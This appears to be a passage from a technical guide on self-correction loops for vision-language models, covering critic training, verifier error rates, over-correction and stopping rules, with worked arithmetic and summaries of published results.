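If poor critiques are what limits correction, a builder can train a model specifically to write them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2-VL 7B in *Critic-V*. GPT-4o inserted between one and five false details into correct answers about images, and three other VLMs wrote critiques of the results. Because the inserted errors were known, a program could score each critique by dividing the number of inserted errors it identified by the number of distinct errors that were either inserted or reported. This penalises invented errors as well as missed ones. GPT-4o's rating of the critique also counted towards the score. The researchers then used 29,012 question-answer pairs with ranked critiques to train the critic to prefer the better ones.

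In the tests, the critic commented once and the answering model revised once. Accuracy rose in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The fairest comparison is with Qwen2-VL 7B as the answering model, because the critic started from the same model (accuracy in %):

| Set-up | MathVista | MMT-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.4 | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| Untrained critic | 63.4 | 57.8 | 82.1 |
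| Trained critic | 73.2 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

The one loss was on MMStar, a general benchmark, where Qwen2-VL 7B fell from 60.7% to 56.2%. The paper does not explain it.

The gains for weaker models are larger but less useful. With the critic, LLaVA-1.5 7B rose from 37.8% to 53.1% on MathVista, but Qwen2-VL 7B, the critic's base model, scores 61.4% without any critic. A builder who has the critic would therefore do better to ask its base model directly. In one printed example, the critique includes the correct option, so the answering model only has to copy it.

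Zhang, Lei and colleagues put the overhead at a few dozen extra tokens per critique. That figure excludes generating the second answer and the memory for a second 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports only net accuracy, so readers can't tell how many correct answers became wrong because of the critic.

### Editing, restarting and remembering

When an answer includes several steps of reasoning, the model can rewrite all of them or keep those before the first error. Loops that produce images involve a similar choice between regenerating and editing. Samanta and colleagues tested keeping the steps before the error in text reasoning. Their system generates the reasoning one step at a time, asks the model for the number of the first faulty step, deletes that step and everything after it, and continues from what remains.

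A new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the steps kept were free of errors as when they still included the actual first error. Easy problems may explain part of this difference, since their errors are probably easier to both find and fix. With no outside help and with critiques passed along, the method matched or beat rewriting the whole answer for all models with at least 14 billion parameters. Smaller models more often cut too late and kept the error. In the growth question about the accounts page, a misread figure is usually the first step, so cutting there means starting again.

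Starting afresh can also fail, because the model may give the same wrong answer again. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, includes an analysis of five models that reviewed their own answers. Of the answers that were wrong both before and after the review, 56.1% had not changed.

A list of rejected answers addresses this directly. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes ProCo, a text-only method that keeps such a list. To check an answer, ProCo hides one important fact in the question, supplies the candidate answer and asks the model to recover the fact. If the recovered fact doesn't match, the candidate goes on the list, and the next prompt repeats the question with a note that the answer is "likely not in" the list. The loop ends when an answer passes, when the model gives the same answer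 twice in a row, or after three rounds. For the accounts page, the check might supply the candidate figure and ask which year stands above it, although nobody has tested ProCo on images.

With GPT-3.5, ProCo raised accuracy on school maths from 78.6% to 87.1%, while an ordinary request to review the answer lowered it to 75.1%. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the check.

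The list of rejected answers is also a compromise between showing the model its full earlier attempts and hiding them. The model sees which answers to avoid but not the reasoning behind them, which therefore cannot mislead it again.

### A closer look at the image

If the model misread the image, a new view may help more than a critique in words. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) describes a correction step built on this idea for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A program computes an uncertainty score for the answer from four signals: the spread of the model's token probabilities, the spread of its attention over the image, the disagreement between repeated answers, and the number of hedging words. If the score is too high, the program finds parts of the image that received little attention and enlarges two of them, by 1.5 and 2 times. The model answers a narrow question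 about each crop, such as whether it contains a fork. Fixed rules then remove, change or soften the original claim. The loop runs for up to three rounds.

Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 80.6% on the hardest part of POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present in a photograph. It reached 78.1% without the enlargement and 77.2% with randomly chosen targets. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, the share of answers with invented content fell from 38.5% to 28.7%. Descriptions of objects improved by about 12 points, but descriptions of relationships improved by only 5, because a magnified crop adds little when the model detects the objects but gets their relationships wrong.

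Correction also made the model miss more of the objects that were present in POPE images. The model answered "yes" to 68.2% of the questions before correction and 56.4% after. POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects. Given that balance, the share of absent objects the model wrongly called present fell from about 42% to 26%, while the share of present objects it missed rose from about 6% to 13%.

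The paper is too careless for readers to rely much on its numbers. It tests only one model and gives the overhead as five times in one place and eight times in another, though its timings (3 and 8 seconds) imply less than three. Its reproducibility statement still refers to "proposed experiments" and "expected performance characteristics". The enlargement step is worth using, but a builder who already knows where the table is should crop there instead of relying on the model's attention.

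### Over-correction

*Over-correction* means changing a right answer into a wrong one. In the materials-science analysis, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the worsened cases, the model flagged something correct as an error and then revised its answer accordingly. The next most common cause was unnecessary changes to rounding or precision, at 8.7%. Easy questions lost the most accuracy because more of their initial answers were right.

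The correction prompt can make a false rejection worse. If it says that a correct answer is wrong, a model that follows the prompt has to change the answer. A list of rejected answers has the same effect. ProCo guards against this by saying only that the right answer is "likely" not on the list, and by accepting an answer that the model repeats.

To estimate the repair and damage rates, a builder needs a set of questions with known answers and has to record each answer before and after correction, since total accuracy hides the damage. Suppose a loop runs one round on 1,000 questions about accounts pages:

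| First answer | Number | Rejected by the verifier | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 80 | 24 of the 80 become wrong |
| Wrong | 200 | 120 | 48 of the 120 become right |

The correction step has a repair rate of 40% (48/120) and a damage rate of 30% (24/80). Accuracy rises from 80.0% to 82.4%. Because the damage rate is based on only 80 rejected right answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 40%.

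Many papers divide by all the wrong answers or all the right answers instead, including those the verifier accepted. In the example, that gives 48/200 = 24% and 24/800 = 3%. These figures describe the whole round, so a better verifier would change them even if the correction step stayed the same. Forcing the model to revise every answer gives different rates again, because the answers a verifier rejects are not a random sample.

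The whole-round rates show when correction pays. Accuracy rises only if

share wrong × repair rate > share right × damage rate

which means that the starting accuracy has to be below repair / (repair + damage). In the example, the limit is 24 / (24 + 3), or about 89%. Samanta and colleagues report that their method, judging its own answers, fixed 10.8% of the wrong ones and broke 3.9% of the right ones, and conclude that it fixes more than it breaks. By the same formula, it would lower accuracy for a model that starts above about 73%, if the rates stayed the same. VISCO's correction gain hides this too, because it gives both rates equal weight however many answers were right at the start.

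Breaking fewer right answers can matter more than fixing more wrong ones. In the school maths test, nearly all of ProCo's advantage over the ordinary review prompt came from leaving right answers alone. ProCo turned 8.2% of answers from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong, compared with 7.6% and 9.1% for the ordinary prompt. These are apparently shares of all questions, since rates this low could not produce ProCo's gain if they were shares of the initially wrong and initially right answers. On that reading, ProCo fixed about 38% of the initially wrong answers and the ordinary prompt about 36%, but ProCo broke about 3% of the initially right answers, compared with about 12% for the ordinary prompt.

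The simplest protection is a correction prompt that lets the model keep its answer. MMRefine's prompt does this by asking for a brief confirmation if the review finds no error. The prompt for the accounts page could ask the model to reread the cell and change the figure only if it can name the heading that contradicts it.

Paik and colleagues tested a more compute-intensive protection, in which the model wrote four reviews and a separate scoring model, VisualPRM-8B, picked one. For Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, false alarms fell from 33% to 20% of correct solutions, and full repairs rose slightly. For GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 7% to 3%, but full repairs also fell, from 29% to 22%. This filter suits a model that raises too many false alarms, but it can reduce full repairs when false alarms are already rare.

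## How wrong answers get accepted

In a loop that stops at the first acceptance, every extra round is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a fairly weak model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions about accounts pages on its first attempt. The verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The correction step fixes 30% of the wrong answers it receives and makes 10% of the right ones wrong.

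### Three rounds of checking

The first check accepts 540 of the 600 right answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. That leaves 60 right answers and 280 wrong ones for the correction step. It damages 6 of the 60 and repairs 84 of the 280, so 138 right answers and 202 wrong ones go into the second check. The same arithmetic gives the third (rounded to whole answers):

| | Right on entering | Wrong on entering | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Share of acceptances that are right |
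|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 600 | 400 | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| Check 2 | 138 | 202 | 124 | 61 | 67% |
| Check 3 | 55 | 100 | 49 | 30 | 62% |

About 76 questions still have no accepted answer after the third check.

The verifier is equally good each time, but its acceptances become less reliable because the answers it receives get worse. The first check removes most of the right answers from the loop, and the correction step repairs less than a third of the wrong ones that remain. Bayes' rule gives the share of acceptances that are right. If q is the share of right answers on entering the round, then

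share right = q(1 − false rejection) / [q(1 − false rejection) + (1 − q)(false acceptance)]

The share of accepted answers that are right is the number of right answers accepted divided by the number of all answers accepted. At the first check, q is 0.6 and the share is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%. At the second, q is 138/340, or 0.41, and the share falls to 67%. At the third, q is 0.35 and the share is 62%.

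The same rule is simpler in odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − false rejection) / false acceptance, which is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 in this example. At the first check, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. At the third, they rise from 0.55 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. With further rounds, the share of acceptances that are right would level off at about 61%. A builder should therefore log the round in which the verifier accepted each answer, since a late acceptance is less likely to be right.

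The loop still helps overall. It accepts 714 right answers, compared with 600 before any checking. But it also accepts 211 wrong ones, which make up 23% of all accepted answers. A wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing each check, so one that stays wrong through every correction has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of passing at least one of three checks.

### Two verifiers with the same J

The verifier in the example has a discrimination, J, of 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is twice the accuracy, minus one, so this verifier would be 80% accurate.

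J alone doesn't determine how far to trust an acceptance. Swapping the two error rates leaves J at 0.6 but gives a much stricter verifier, whose acceptances multiply the odds by 7 instead of 3. Over the same three checks, the two verifiers compare as follows:

| False acceptance | False rejection | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Never accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 714 | 211 | 76 |
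| 10% | 30% | 711 | 85 | 204 |

The strict verifier approves far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, but it leaves 204 questions unresolved and requires 864 corrections between checks instead of 495. It is the better choice if a person can review the unresolved pages, but less attractive if the loop must return an answer for every question.

### Misreading the image twice

These calculations assume independent errors: a wrong answer has the same 30% chance of acceptance at every check, whatever caused the mistake. This assumption fails when a model repeats its own misreading. Suppose half of the 400 wrong answers come from misreadings that the verifier repeats. At the first check, it accepts all 200 of these and 30% of the rest, for a total of 260. The false acceptance rate rises to 65%, J falls to 0.25, and only 67.5% of the accepted answers are right. Correction also becomes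 less effective, because the model gets the same wrong figure when it rereads the page.

Jin and colleagues found that six small VLMs accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers about medical images. To test whether the models were lenient in general or especially lenient towards their own answers, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. That would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to between 70% and 90%.

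General favouritism explains part of this, since the models also preferred their own right answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones, but the estimates for three of the six models were also consistent with no difference.

Tests that use planted errors or another model's mistakes will probably underestimate the rate of false acceptance, so the test set has to consist of the generator's own wrong answers.

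Hiding the candidate answer doesn't solve the problem. When the models answered 1,503 of the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and about three quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it. The verifiers also depended little on the particular image. When it was replaced with a similar one from the same dataset, they still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 79.6% of the correct ones. The replacement may sometimes have shown the same medical finding, so this doesn't prove that the verifiers ignored the image. A test of one model, Phi-4, gives stronger evidence of poor checking. It accepted both answers in 63 of 68 pairs of opposite yes-or-no answers to the same question.

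Repeating the check lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6% in a loop that passed the verdict and explanation back to the model for up to five rounds. Of the answers that started out wrong, 87.7% led to at least one false acceptance.

### How well models check images

The most systematic measurement outside medicine is ViVerBench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, built while developing a verifier for loops that edit generated images. It has 3,594 items in 16 tasks. Each asks for a true-or-false judgement, such as whether a picture matches its description or a path through a maze is valid. Half of the items are true. People judged 93.2% correctly, and the best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 74.5%. Some of the scores (in %):

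| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 tasks | 93.2 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Interface screenshots | 93.5 | 91.2 | 85.6 |
| Bounding boxes | 96.1 | 87.5 | 83.1 |
| Counting | 91.8 | 69.8 | 65.9 |
| Charts | 92.8 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Mazes | 99.7 | 58.0 | 50.7 |

Because the items are balanced, these scores convert directly into J. Gemini's overall J was 0.49 and the human J was 0.86. The verifier in the 1,000-question example has a J of 0.6, so it is better than any model in the test. On mazes, all nine models scored between 50.3% and 58.7%, and guessing would score 50%. The scores don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

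When a stricter scoring rule also required the model to explain correctly why a false item was false, GPT-5's maze score dropped from 50.7% to 31.7%. On 19% of the maze items, it had rejected a wrong path for the wrong reason, and in a self-correction loop that reason would have become the critique.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the benchmark is now more useful for comparing tasks than for judging current systems. Newer results on related tests vary widely between models. *CDH-Bench* (2026) includes yes-or-no questions about pictures that defy common sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.3% of them correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 63.7% correctly, compared with 93.3% on ordinary pictures. A model that relies on what is usual instead of what is visible may repeat its mistake when it checks its answer. For example, if an accounts page puts the older year first, where most put the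 newer one, the model could mix up the years both when it answers and when it checks.

Checking scientific drawings is harder still, because the verifier needs subject knowledge as well as accurate visual perception. In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a 1,350-item benchmark for this, with errors such as a circuit wired in series when the task required a parallel one. They describe verification as a critical bottleneck for this kind of image.

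The comparison of majority voting with a model's own choice in *Aha Moment Revisited* covered five VLMs trained with reinforcement learning and 754 geometry questions (GeoQA). With four answers per question, the results (accuracy in %) were as follows, including a version in which the model chose without seeing the diagram:

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Own choice, with image | Own choice, without image |
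|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Wu, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight answers per question and on MathVista, a broader set of visual maths problems. The vote beat the model's own choice in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception in the table was R1-VL-7B, whose own choice won by less than half a point. The two VLAA-Thinker models did so badly partly because they tended to solve the problem again when asked to choose.

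The results don't support the paper's other conclusion, that verifiers do better without the image. In the table, withholding the diagram helped the two VLAA-Thinker models by 2 to 4 points and slightly hurt the other three. Over all 20 combinations, it helped in ten, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. On MathVista, VLAA-Thinker-7B lost 7.3 points without the image when choosing among four answers. A fairer conclusion is that these models made little consistent use of the image when judging their own work.

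That may not apply to other kinds of checking. In *M2-Verify* (2026), models judged whether scientific claims agreed with the accompanying images and text. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts) on medical claims from 73.0% to 56.4%. Checking a claim against a picture may require a model to use the picture, whereas a model choosing among four written solutions can compare them with each other.

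### The precedent in text

Text-only loops had already failed in a similar way, though often because the model rejected correct answers. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve problems, then check and correct its answers, for up to 15 rounds. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks) and a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. They then replaced GPT-4's verdict with that of a *sound verifier*, a program that is always right. It checks answers against the rules of the problem, without an answer key, so the set-up doesn't rely on oracle stopping.

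The first three columns below give accuracy and the last two give GPT-4's error rates as a verifier (all in %). In these runs, the program reported only whether the answer was right.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as verifier | Program as verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
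| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

On graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, including the correct ones, so the loop continued until it had replaced them with worse ones. As with CogVLM, verdict accuracy was misleadingly high, at 72.4% and 79.6% respectively, although J was close to zero on both tasks.

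On the Game of 24, J was 0.69, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on ViVerBench, but the loop gained nothing because only 5% of first answers were right. If the measured error rates apply to those answers, Bayes' rule implies that only 29% of the ones accepted at the first check would be right. A verifier that works well on easy pages can therefore fail on hard ones, even with the same error rates.

The sound verifier also made most of the feedback unnecessary. In one test, GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each problem, seeing only the original prompt with no history or critique, and the verifier accepted any correct answer. Accuracy on the four tasks was 28%, 40%, 68% and 9%. These results are close to those with feedback, except that telling GPT-4 the first error in a Blocksworld plan raised accuracy to 87%.

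GPT-4 is an old model, and training has since improved self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small text models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. The arithmetic behind the failures still applies to any verifier.

### Lowering false acceptance

**A different verifier.** The results on models checking their own errors are the best argument for using a second model as the verifier. In a text-only example from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each command-line task, which raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 92.1%, so the verifier captured a little over a third of the possible gain.

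Verifiers differ widely in how many right answers they reject while screening out wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers for text models, cites one language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised scoring model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At AceMath-7B-RM's rates, the first check in the 1,000-question example would approve 8 wrong answers instead of 120, but it would send 235 right answers to the correction step instead of 60. The 2.0% was measured on artificially corrupted answers, however, and the rate may be higher for mistakes a generator makes naturally.

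Adding judges does not add a proportional amount of independent evidence. The review cites a panel of nine leading models that provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because the models tended to be wrong on the same items. Some judges also accept answers with no content. Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A program can screen out such answers before they reach the verifier, while wrongly rejecting almost no answers.

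**Repeated votes.** The builder can also run the same verifier several times on one answer and accept only if every verdict is positive. With independent errors, two checks would cut false acceptance from 30% to 9%, while false rejection would rise from 10% to 19%. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out what happens when the errors are correlated. If a is the false acceptance rate and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, then

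chance that both checks accept = a² + ρa(1 − a)

With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, this is 15.3% instead of 9%. Applied to the 600 right and 400 wrong first answers of the example, Han's model gives:

| Acceptances required | Right accepted | Wrong accepted, independent checks | Wrong accepted, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 486 | 36 | 61 |
| 3 | 437 | 11 | 38 |
| 5 | 354 | 1 | 20 |

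The column of right answers assumes independent false rejections. If those are correlated too, repeated checks lose fewer right answers.

Correlation matters more with each added check, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the verifier accepts most reliably. If it accepts 40 of the 400 every time, repeating the check will not remove them. Extra checks can even make the accepted answers less accurate. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers start out right, and the verifier accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that pass every check rises from 69.0% with one check to 78.7% with five, then falls to 62.3% with twenty. By that point nearly all the right answers have failed at least one check, and a few wrong ones that almost always pass make up a growing share of the rest.

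Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but the correlation between repeated checks is easy to measure. The builder runs the verifier twice on each of the generator's known wrong answers, with some randomness in its sampling, and counts how often it accepts the answer both times. If a single check accepts 30% of these answers, repeats are worth paying for when both checks accept about 9%, but not when both accept nearly 30%, because the second check then catches few of the errors the first missed.

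Jin and colleagues tested majority voting over nine verdicts on two medical datasets. The verifiers still accepted 76% of the wrong answers, about the same as with a single verdict. The test was unfavourable to voting because they had turned off random sampling, which makes nine verdicts from one model nearly identical.

**A test that separates two answers.** Their own remedy, MirageCheck, gives the verifier a narrower visual question. It rechecks only the answers that the first check accepted, using the same model in fresh contexts:

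1. The model answers the question again without seeing the candidate. From the two answers, but without the image, it writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
2. It answers that question from the image, with both answers hidden.
3. It decides which of the two answers fits the observation, without knowing which was the candidate. If the candidate loses, the program withdraws the acceptance.

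For the accounts page, the candidate might be the 2024 figure and the rival the 2023 figure. The neutral question could then be which year is printed above the right-hand column. The rival is only used to find this question, so it doesn't matter much if it is also wrong, as long as it differs from the candidate on the point being checked.

On PMC-VQA, one of the five medical datasets, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 40.3% and raised false rejection from 14.8% to 31.4%. J rose from 0.13 to 0.28, a real improvement, though the verifier remains poor. Withdrawing acceptances whenever the second answer differed from the first gave 64.9% false acceptance, 18.7% false rejection and a J of 0.16. The paper also compares MirageCheck with what it describes as an equal number of random withdrawals, but the reported rates imply far fewer than MirageCheck made. This comparison was unnecessary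 because random withdrawal lowers the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same proportion, so it cannot raise J.

In the five-round loop, accuracy fell to 38.6% with ordinary verification but stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck. That was almost no gain over the first answers, and MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per question.

A tool that reads the page independently doesn't share the model's perceptual biases, but its output must be relevant to the actual error. Jin and colleagues gave five verifiers questions about whether a marked region lay left or right of the image's centre, or above or below it. When the verifiers also received the coordinate needed for the answer, they gave a correct verdict in 57.3% of all attempts, compared with 48.3% without any coordinate and 44.3% with the other coordinate, which was equally accurate but irrelevant.

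For the accounts page, the position of each year heading relative to the chosen figure may therefore help more than a plain text-recognition transcript. A program that adds up the column would catch a misread digit, but it would accept the 2024 figure if the model had read the entire 2024 column by mistake, because that column adds up too. It would also reject correct figures when rounding leaves the printed total off by one. Allowing a difference of one prevents this, but then a figure whose last digit was misread by one can pass.

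## Choosing the rule for stopping

The loop in the opening example ends at the first acceptance, but there are other options. A stopping rule has to settle whether to correct again and which answer to return at the end. Many loops return the latest answer, which is risky if corrections often damage right ones. The main rules are:

| Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptance | One verdict per round | Each round gives wrong answers another chance to pass |
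| Confidence threshold | A confidence score and a cut-off | A cut-off that suits one task can do harm on another |
| Several votes | Several verdicts on each answer | The votes can repeat the same mistake |
| Consecutive passes | Two or more acceptances in a row | More right answers fail, and the loop may reach its cap |
| Unchanged answer | Only a comparison with the previous answer | A repeated misreading looks like a settled answer |
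| Best answer so far | A comparison or stored scores | The verifier may prefer the worse answer |

### Verdicts, confidence and votes

Loops that work with images commonly stop at the first acceptance. Self-RefineVQA does this, and so does the self-refinement method in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025), which ends when the model finds nothing left to refine. Sherlock can stop when a separate verifier approves. The rule works best in the first round, because later acceptances are less reliable.

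Some loops use a numerical confidence threshold instead of a verdict to decide when to stop. The loop in *Coherent Multimodal Reasoning with Iterative Self-Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2025) ends when confidence is high or after three rounds. Sanogo and Ardiccioni's loop stops when its uncertainty score falls below a threshold or barely changes between rounds. If the model is stuck, the second condition can return an answer that is still very uncertain.

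A stricter threshold for stopping can lower accuracy. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu and colleagues collected eight verdicts per round on text problems. In a setting where corrections usually did harm, stopping at a simple majority left 69.0% of the final answers right. Requiring 85% of the verdicts (seven out of eight) lowered this to 56.2%, because more right answers went to the correction step. On images, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) found in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* that stopping when the model was confident or when the bounding box stopped moving did worse than returning the first box.

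With several votes, the builder also chooses how many must agree to accept an answer. The running example has a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. If errors are independent, requiring a majority of three votes lowers these to 21.6% and 2.8%. Requiring all three, as calculated earlier, blocks more wrong answers than a majority does, but also more right ones.

Requiring consecutive passes is like requiring a unanimous vote, except that the loop saves calls by stopping at the first rejection. Huang and Yang (2025) used this rule for written proofs in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their loop accepted a proof only if it passed the verifier five times in a row. With this system, each of three models solved five of the six IMO problems. Huang and Yang thought a few more runs would very likely catch any critical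 error the verifier had missed, but they did not measure this.

*PhysicsMinions* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to physics olympiad problems with diagrams. The system turns each diagram into a structured description, writes a solution, and checks it first for physical consistency and then for logic and arithmetic. It accepts a solution after two passes in a row and starts a new one after two failures in a row. On the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, the open model Intern-S1 scored 20.8 out of 29.4 in this system with two required passes, and 15.9 on its own. Requiring more passes lowered the score. On one sample question, requiring three passes used about 1.9 times as many tokens as requiring two, and requiring five used 3.2 times as many.

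Yu and colleagues suggest that requiring extra passes causes overthinking, but the iteration limit may also be responsible. Their printed algorithm allows at most five iterations, so if it requires five passes, one failure makes acceptance impossible. It also rewrites the solution before every check, so consecutive passes may be for different versions. *P1-VL* (2026) later added the whole system to a stronger model, whose average exam score rose from 39.3 to 40.9, but this result doesn't show how much the stopping rule contributed.

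For the 1,000 accounts questions, the effect of requiring two passes is easy to calculate. As before, there are three rounds of checking, the repair rate is 30% and the damage rate is 10%:

| Rule | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Never accepted | Corrections between checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 714 | 211 | 76 | 495 |
| Two passes, independent errors | 746 | 76 | 179 | 760 |
| Two passes, correlation of 0.3 between false acceptances | 731 | 122 | 147 | 702 |

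The second pass rejects more right answers in each round, but the loop still accepts more right answers in total because the second pass also catches more wrong ones, and the correction step repairs some of these. This advantage could disappear if the correction step did more harm.

### Stopping when the answer stays the same

CRITIC and ProCo also stop when a correction returns the same answer, which a program can detect without a verifier. Further attempts after that often don't help. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), agents rarely found a new approach after the third attempt and mostly reused earlier sequences of tool calls with minor changes.

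But an unchanged answer can still be wrong. On the accounts pages, the correction step leaves 70% of wrong answers wrong. If 56.1% of those come back unchanged, as in the materials-science analysis, then stopping on a repeated answer would accept about 39% of all wrong answers. That would be like using a verifier with a 39% false acceptance rate, and repeated misreadings could push the rate higher.

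### Keeping the best answer so far

A loop can also store its best answer and replace it only when a correction produces a better one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Volcano*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to do this. GPT-3.5 wrote the feedback for the training data from text descriptions of the images, and the datasets' correct answers served as the revisions. The resulting model, Volcano, works as follows:

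1. It answers the question and stores this answer as the best so far.
2. It writes feedback on the stored answer and uses it to write a revision.
3. It compares the two answers with the image and question in the prompt. Their order is random, because models may favour whichever answer comes first or second.
4. If the revision wins, it becomes the stored answer and the loop returns to step 2, for up to three rounds. If the stored answer wins, the loop ends and returns it.

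The comparison was essential to the gain. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 5:

| Version of Volcano 7B | Score | Answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 2.45 | 52% |
| Revision without comparison | 2.33 | 56% |
| Full loop, one round | 2.54 | 51% |
| Full loop, three rounds | 2.60 | 49% |

Without the comparison, revision made the answers worse. But the test has only 96 questions, so the difference between 52% and 49% is about three answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model finds it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones than to answer correctly at first. Such a small test is weak evidence for that, and the later tests of self-verification on medical images found that models judged their answers very poorly.

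Volcano's comparison also decides both which answer to keep and whether to stop. When a revision loses, it makes sense to keep the old answer, but it may not make sense to stop, since another attempt might succeed. If both answers are wrong, the loop still returns one of them, so a builder who wants to reject unreliable answers also needs an acceptance check.

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found a similar benefit in text. When a model kept refining its answers without a judge, the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. When a judge chose between the old and new answers, later answers won more consistently.

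### When another correction pays

None of these rules directly asks whether another correction is likely to help. VRR-Stop, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, does. Let b be the probability that the current answer is right. One more correction changes the probability of a right answer by

(1 − b) × repair rate − b × damage rate

This is positive only while

b < repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

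This is the same fraction that earlier gave the starting accuracy below which a round of correction raises accuracy, now applied to a single answer. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, the boundary is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The loop should correct an answer that is less than 75% likely to be right, and otherwise stop.

The boundary is also the accuracy that the loop approaches if it keeps correcting every answer. At these rates, a starting accuracy of 60% rises to 66% after one round and 69.6% after two, approaching 75%. An accuracy of 90% falls to 84% after one round and also approaches 75%. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates for text models and describes separate work by Liu and Meng that applies them to repeated revision.

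The verifier's votes are used to estimate b. Let p be the probability before voting, and suppose that s of m votes accept the answer. Bayes' rule gives

b = pR / [pR + (1 − p)W]

where

R = (1 − false rejection rate)^s × (false rejection rate)^(m − s)

W = (false acceptance rate)^s × (1 − false acceptance rate)^(m − s)

R measures how well the votes fit a right answer, and W measures how well they fit a wrong one. At the rates in the running example, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3, as before, and each rejection divides them by 7 (0.7 / 0.1). Rejections count for more because this verifier rarely rejects a right answer.

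Before any votes, 60% of the answers are right, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Two acceptances and one rejection change them to 1.5 × 3 × 3 / 7, or about 1.93 to 1, which gives b = 0.66. All the possible results of three votes are:

| Acceptances | b | Damage rate 10% (boundary 0.75) | Damage rate 30% (boundary 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.98 | Stop | Stop |
| 2 of 3 | 0.66 | Correct | Stop |
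| 1 of 3 | 0.08 | Correct | Correct |
| 0 of 3 | 0.004 | Correct | Correct |

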